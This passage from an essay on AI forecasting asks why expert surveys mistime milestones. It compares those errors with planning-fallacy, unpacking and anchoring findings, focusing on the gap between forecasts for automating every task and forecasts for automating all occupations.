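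The short forecast, for the end of 2026, was probably too late. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR measured a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Central tendency and unexpected growth in computing could each explain this error, but they imply different errors in the forecast for the eight-hour horizon. If central tendency is the main cause, that forecast should be late by a smaller factor than the short one, or even too early. If the eight-hour horizon arrives earlier than forecast by the same factor or a larger one, central tendency isn't the main cause.

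### Results without precedent

Novelty might explain some of the errors in AI forecasts, but not all of them. People overestimated how long their first origami rabbits would take, so forecasters might also expect unprecedented results later than they arrive. This would fit the mathematical problem that AI solved 24 years before the median forecast, because no person had solved it either. But AI also wrote good school essays earlier than forecast, although people have written millions of them. The forecast for the Putnam competition was also too late, although its questions have known solutions. Rapid growth in computing could explain all three errors.

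Some unprecedented work has also taken far longer than its planners hoped. In 1955, four scientists proposed that ten people spend two months of the following summer at Dartmouth College studying how to make machines use language, form concepts and improve themselves. The scientists promised only "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems, but Armstrong and colleagues judge that the four badly underestimated all of them. The four had a strong record of turning hard problems into simple models, and the new problems looked similar to ones they had solved. Students in the toy castle experiments made a comparable mistake when they seemed to judge how long a new task would take by the length of the one they had just done.

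Two questions from the 2023 survey would make a fairer test because they concern the same kind of work. Grace and colleagues report that researchers expected AI to be able to replicate a high-quality machine-learning paper 12 years after the survey, and to research and write a new one after 19. If people overestimate the time needed for unprecedented results, the forecast for the new paper should be too late by a larger factor than the forecast for the replication. If both forecasts are too late by the same factor, faster computing is the better explanation.

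### Work that nobody listed

Forecasters could overlook part of the work, like the woman organising her first conference. They would then predict too early a date for milestones that involve many steps outside the laboratory. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* argues that people discover the size of some problems only as they work on them. In its example of self-driving cars, engineers find out how many unusual situations remain only after the cars can handle ordinary roads.

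Laundry folding fits this account because a shop contains more kinds of garment, and more ways to drop one, than a forecaster is likely to imagine. The survey asked when milestones would be feasible, so delays in selling or approving a robot shouldn't count, but the difficulty of folding awkward garments should.

The rival explanation is Moravec's paradox, the observation that abstract reasoning is relatively easy for computers while movement and perception are hard, and that the reverse is true for people. A forecaster who judges a milestone by how hard it is for a person will predict too early a date for laundry and too late a date for the Putnam competition. The paradox therefore explains both errors, while hidden steps explain only the first. GPT-5 may have made a related mistake when it chose the harder-looking of two tasks as the slower one.

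Respondents to the 2016 survey also forecast when a robot with ordinary hardware could assemble any LEGO set from the pieces and the printed instructions. This forecast could help to show whether the error comes from hidden steps or from the difficulty of handling objects, because the instructions list every step, though not every movement of the robot's fingers. If hidden steps cause the error, the LEGO forecast should be more accurate than the laundry forecast. If both are too early by the same factor, the difficulty probably lies in handling objects. Two milestones would be weak evidence, however, and a better study would also include office jobs with many unlisted steps and no robot.

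### Outsiders and insiders

Observers expected a student to finish her computer assignment later than she expected to. By analogy, outsiders should predict later dates for AI milestones than the teams trying to reach them do. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the median member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected much slower progress than the heads of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic did. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) describes a survey in which people working on artificial general intelligence gave earlier dates for human-level AI than other respondents did.

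But these insiders differ from outsiders in more than their role. People may join a field because they already think it will succeed soon. Toby Walsh makes a similar point about that survey in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). The head of an AI company also has to impress investors and customers, which could encourage optimism, as the prospect of a tax refund seems to have done.

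Other results don't follow the expected order. In Walsh's own survey, non-experts were furthest from the work but gave the earliest median date for human-level AI, 2039, compared with 2061 among AI experts and 2065 among robotics experts. The non-experts were readers of an online article about a poker program that had beaten professionals, which may have impressed them. In the 2026 panel, the public gave the latest date for the eight-hour horizon, but superforecasters gave an earlier date than experts. Armstrong and colleagues found no visible difference between expert and non-expert predictions in their collection.

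Observers of everyday tasks are more cautious mainly when they can allow for someone's delays, and it isn't obvious what the equivalent knowledge about an AI company would be. To test whether being involved makes people optimistic, a researcher could ask employees of several companies when their own company and each of its rivals will reach the same milestone. If it does, employees should give earlier dates for their own company than its rivals' employees give for it. If the two sets of dates agree, the gap between insiders' and outsiders' forecasts must have another cause, such as who chooses to work at AI companies.

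### All tasks and all occupations

The clearest parallel with the laboratory experiments comes from two nearly identical questions. In the surveys, some researchers estimated when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated when all occupations would be fully automatable. The table gives the years in which the combined forecasts reached 50%.

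| Survey | Every task | All occupations | Gap (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation. The forecast date for machines being able to do every occupation therefore shouldn't be later than the date for every task, yet it is later by two generations. Between 2016 and 2022, the two dates also moved in opposite directions.

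The researchers who were asked about occupations first estimated when four particular occupations would be automated. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated, estimated when that would happen, and finally estimated when all occupations would be automated. Among those who answered in years in 2016, the median estimates were 10 years for truck drivers, 30 for surgeons, 13.5 for retail salespeople, 50 for AI researchers, 100 for the late occupation and 90 for all occupations. Those asked about all tasks, without these earlier questions, gave a median of 40 years.

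This is much like unpacking. A researcher who has just pictured an AI doing a surgeon's job may notice difficulties that the phrase "every task" didn't bring to mind. The effect is also in the same direction as in most unpacking experiments. The gap was wider still among researchers who gave probabilities. Their median estimate of the chance of success within 20 years was 10% for every task and 0.01% for all occupations.

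Anchoring could produce the same result. People had just answered 100 years for one of the last occupations to be automated, and they then gave a similar answer, 90 years, for all occupations. The second answer should be at least as long as the first, because machines can't automate every occupation before they automate that one. Perhaps people started from their previous answer and hardly adjusted it.

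The comparison with unpacking is limited because durations add up when one person does the parts of a job in turn, but different teams can automate different occupations at the same time. The date for automating all occupations is therefore the date for the slowest. Open Philanthropy (2016) notes that by the time a machine matches people at the last occupation, it will probably far surpass them at many or most others. Mentioning truck drivers therefore shouldn't change the forecast for all occupations, but mentioning an occupation that is very slow to automate could change it a great deal.

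Going through occupations one by one may also make people notice how many things have to succeed. If ten occupations each had an 80% chance of being automatable by a certain year, and the chances were independent, the chance that all ten would be automatable by then would be only about 11%. The true chance would be higher, because one advance in AI would help with many occupations at once. Someone who considers occupations separately could miss that connection and predict too late a date.

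The two questions also differed in ways other than the list of occupations. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, and point out that only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents may also have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or estimated when employers would actually replace people rather than when it would be feasible. With so many differences, the surveys can't show how much of the gap comes from listing occupations.

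An experiment could separate these causes by asking four groups about either tasks or occupations, with or without the list beforehand, and giving them all the same assumption about science. If the list is responsible, it should make both dates later, and the two dates should agree when there is no list. If the word "occupations" is responsible, the date for occupations should stay late even without the list. A fifth group could first name an occupation likely to be among the first to be automated, to test whether an early anchor makes the final date earlier.

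It would still not show which answer was more accurate, since neither milestone's date has arrived. But the gap matters for anyone comparing forecasts. AI Impacts warns that the published timeline of the 2016 results mixes milestones from different sets of questions. "AI researcher" comes from the set about occupations, and "math research" from the set about narrow tasks. A reader of the timeline might conclude that researchers thought AI research much harder to automate than mathematics, but part of the difference may come from asking about a job rather than a task.
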